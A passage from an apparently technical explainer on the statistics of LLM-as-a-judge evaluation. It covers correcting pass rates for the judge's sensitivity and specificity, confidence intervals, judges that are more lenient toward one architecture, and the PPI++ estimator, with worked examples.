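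With these error rates, the raw pass rate overstates the share of sound decisions when that share is below 89% and understates it when it is above 89%. A lenient judge therefore inflates the scores of bad agents most, which makes the difference between good and bad agents look smaller than it is.

The corrected estimate is also less certain than the raw one, because sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of labels. If the judge scored $n$ decisions and people labelled $m_1$ sound and $m_0$ unsound ones, the variance is approximately

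$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

With 1,000 judged decisions and 200 labelled ones (146 sound and 54 unsound), the best estimate is 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 82%. Ignoring the judge's errors would have given a much narrower interval, 78% to 82%, which excludes the best estimate. Both intervals treat the decisions as independent, so they should be wider if several decisions come from the same agent.

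The correction can be useless when there are very few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only three labels in one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Another problem is that the denominator is close to zero when the judge does hardly better than chance, which greatly magnifies small errors in the numerator.

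### When the judge is more lenient towards one architecture

Comparing two architectures is riskier than scoring one, because the judge may make different errors on each. A belief field that sounds plausible can make a bad decision look reasonable, while a bare comment has no such help. In this invented example, both kinds of agent make sound decisions 70% of the time:

| | Direct prompting | BDI agent |
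| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly sound decisions | 70% | 70% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Judge's pass rate | 69% | 81.5% |
| Corrected using the judge's errors on direct prompting | 70% | 88% |
| Corrected using the judge's errors on the same method | 70% | 70% |

The judge's errors create a false lead of 12.5 points. If a researcher labelled only the directly prompted agents and applied the judge's error rates on them to both methods, the correction would increase the false lead to 18 points. The correction works only if people label a sample from each method.

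Something similar happened with real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions had known answers, so Fiedler could calculate that Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference.

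The judge was bad at assessing both models, but much worse with Gemma than with Qwen. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but produced an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

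$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of labelled decisions that people passed, and the two $p$ terms are the judge's pass rates for all decisions and for the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ is close to zero when the judge is bad. For example, people might pass 68% of the labelled decisions, while the judge passes 80% of the labelled decisions and 82% of all decisions. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the estimate is 68% + 0.5 × (82% − 80%), or 69%. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead of 14.9 points was still too large.

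Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim if either is low or differs between systems. Zhang and colleagues report neither for POSIM's four methods, so nobody can apply these corrections to their scores. Their scores are also graded rather than pass or fail, but a judge can still grade some methods more leniently than others.

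### When a judge is worth using

LLM judges make studies possible that would otherwise be far too expensive. *Stable Personas* used 22,620 ratings by LLMs and 100 by the five psychologists. A judge can also apply the same instructions to every record, and other researchers can rerun it if they have the prompt and the exact model version. *Judge's Verdict* classed four of its 54 judges as more consistent than people, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake throughout a study.

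But using a judge doesn't always improve the estimate. In the example with 200 labels, the researcher could report the share of sound decisions in that random sample without using a judge. If that share is 73%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Adding 1,000 verdicts from the judge with a specificity of 0.60 and applying the correction gives a margin of about 9 points, so the researcher would do better without the judge. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the margin would be about 5 points.

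In either case, the researcher can reuse the 200 labels to compare other judges on the same decisions, then test the most accurate one on a few newly labeled decisions, because it may have scored highest partly by chance.
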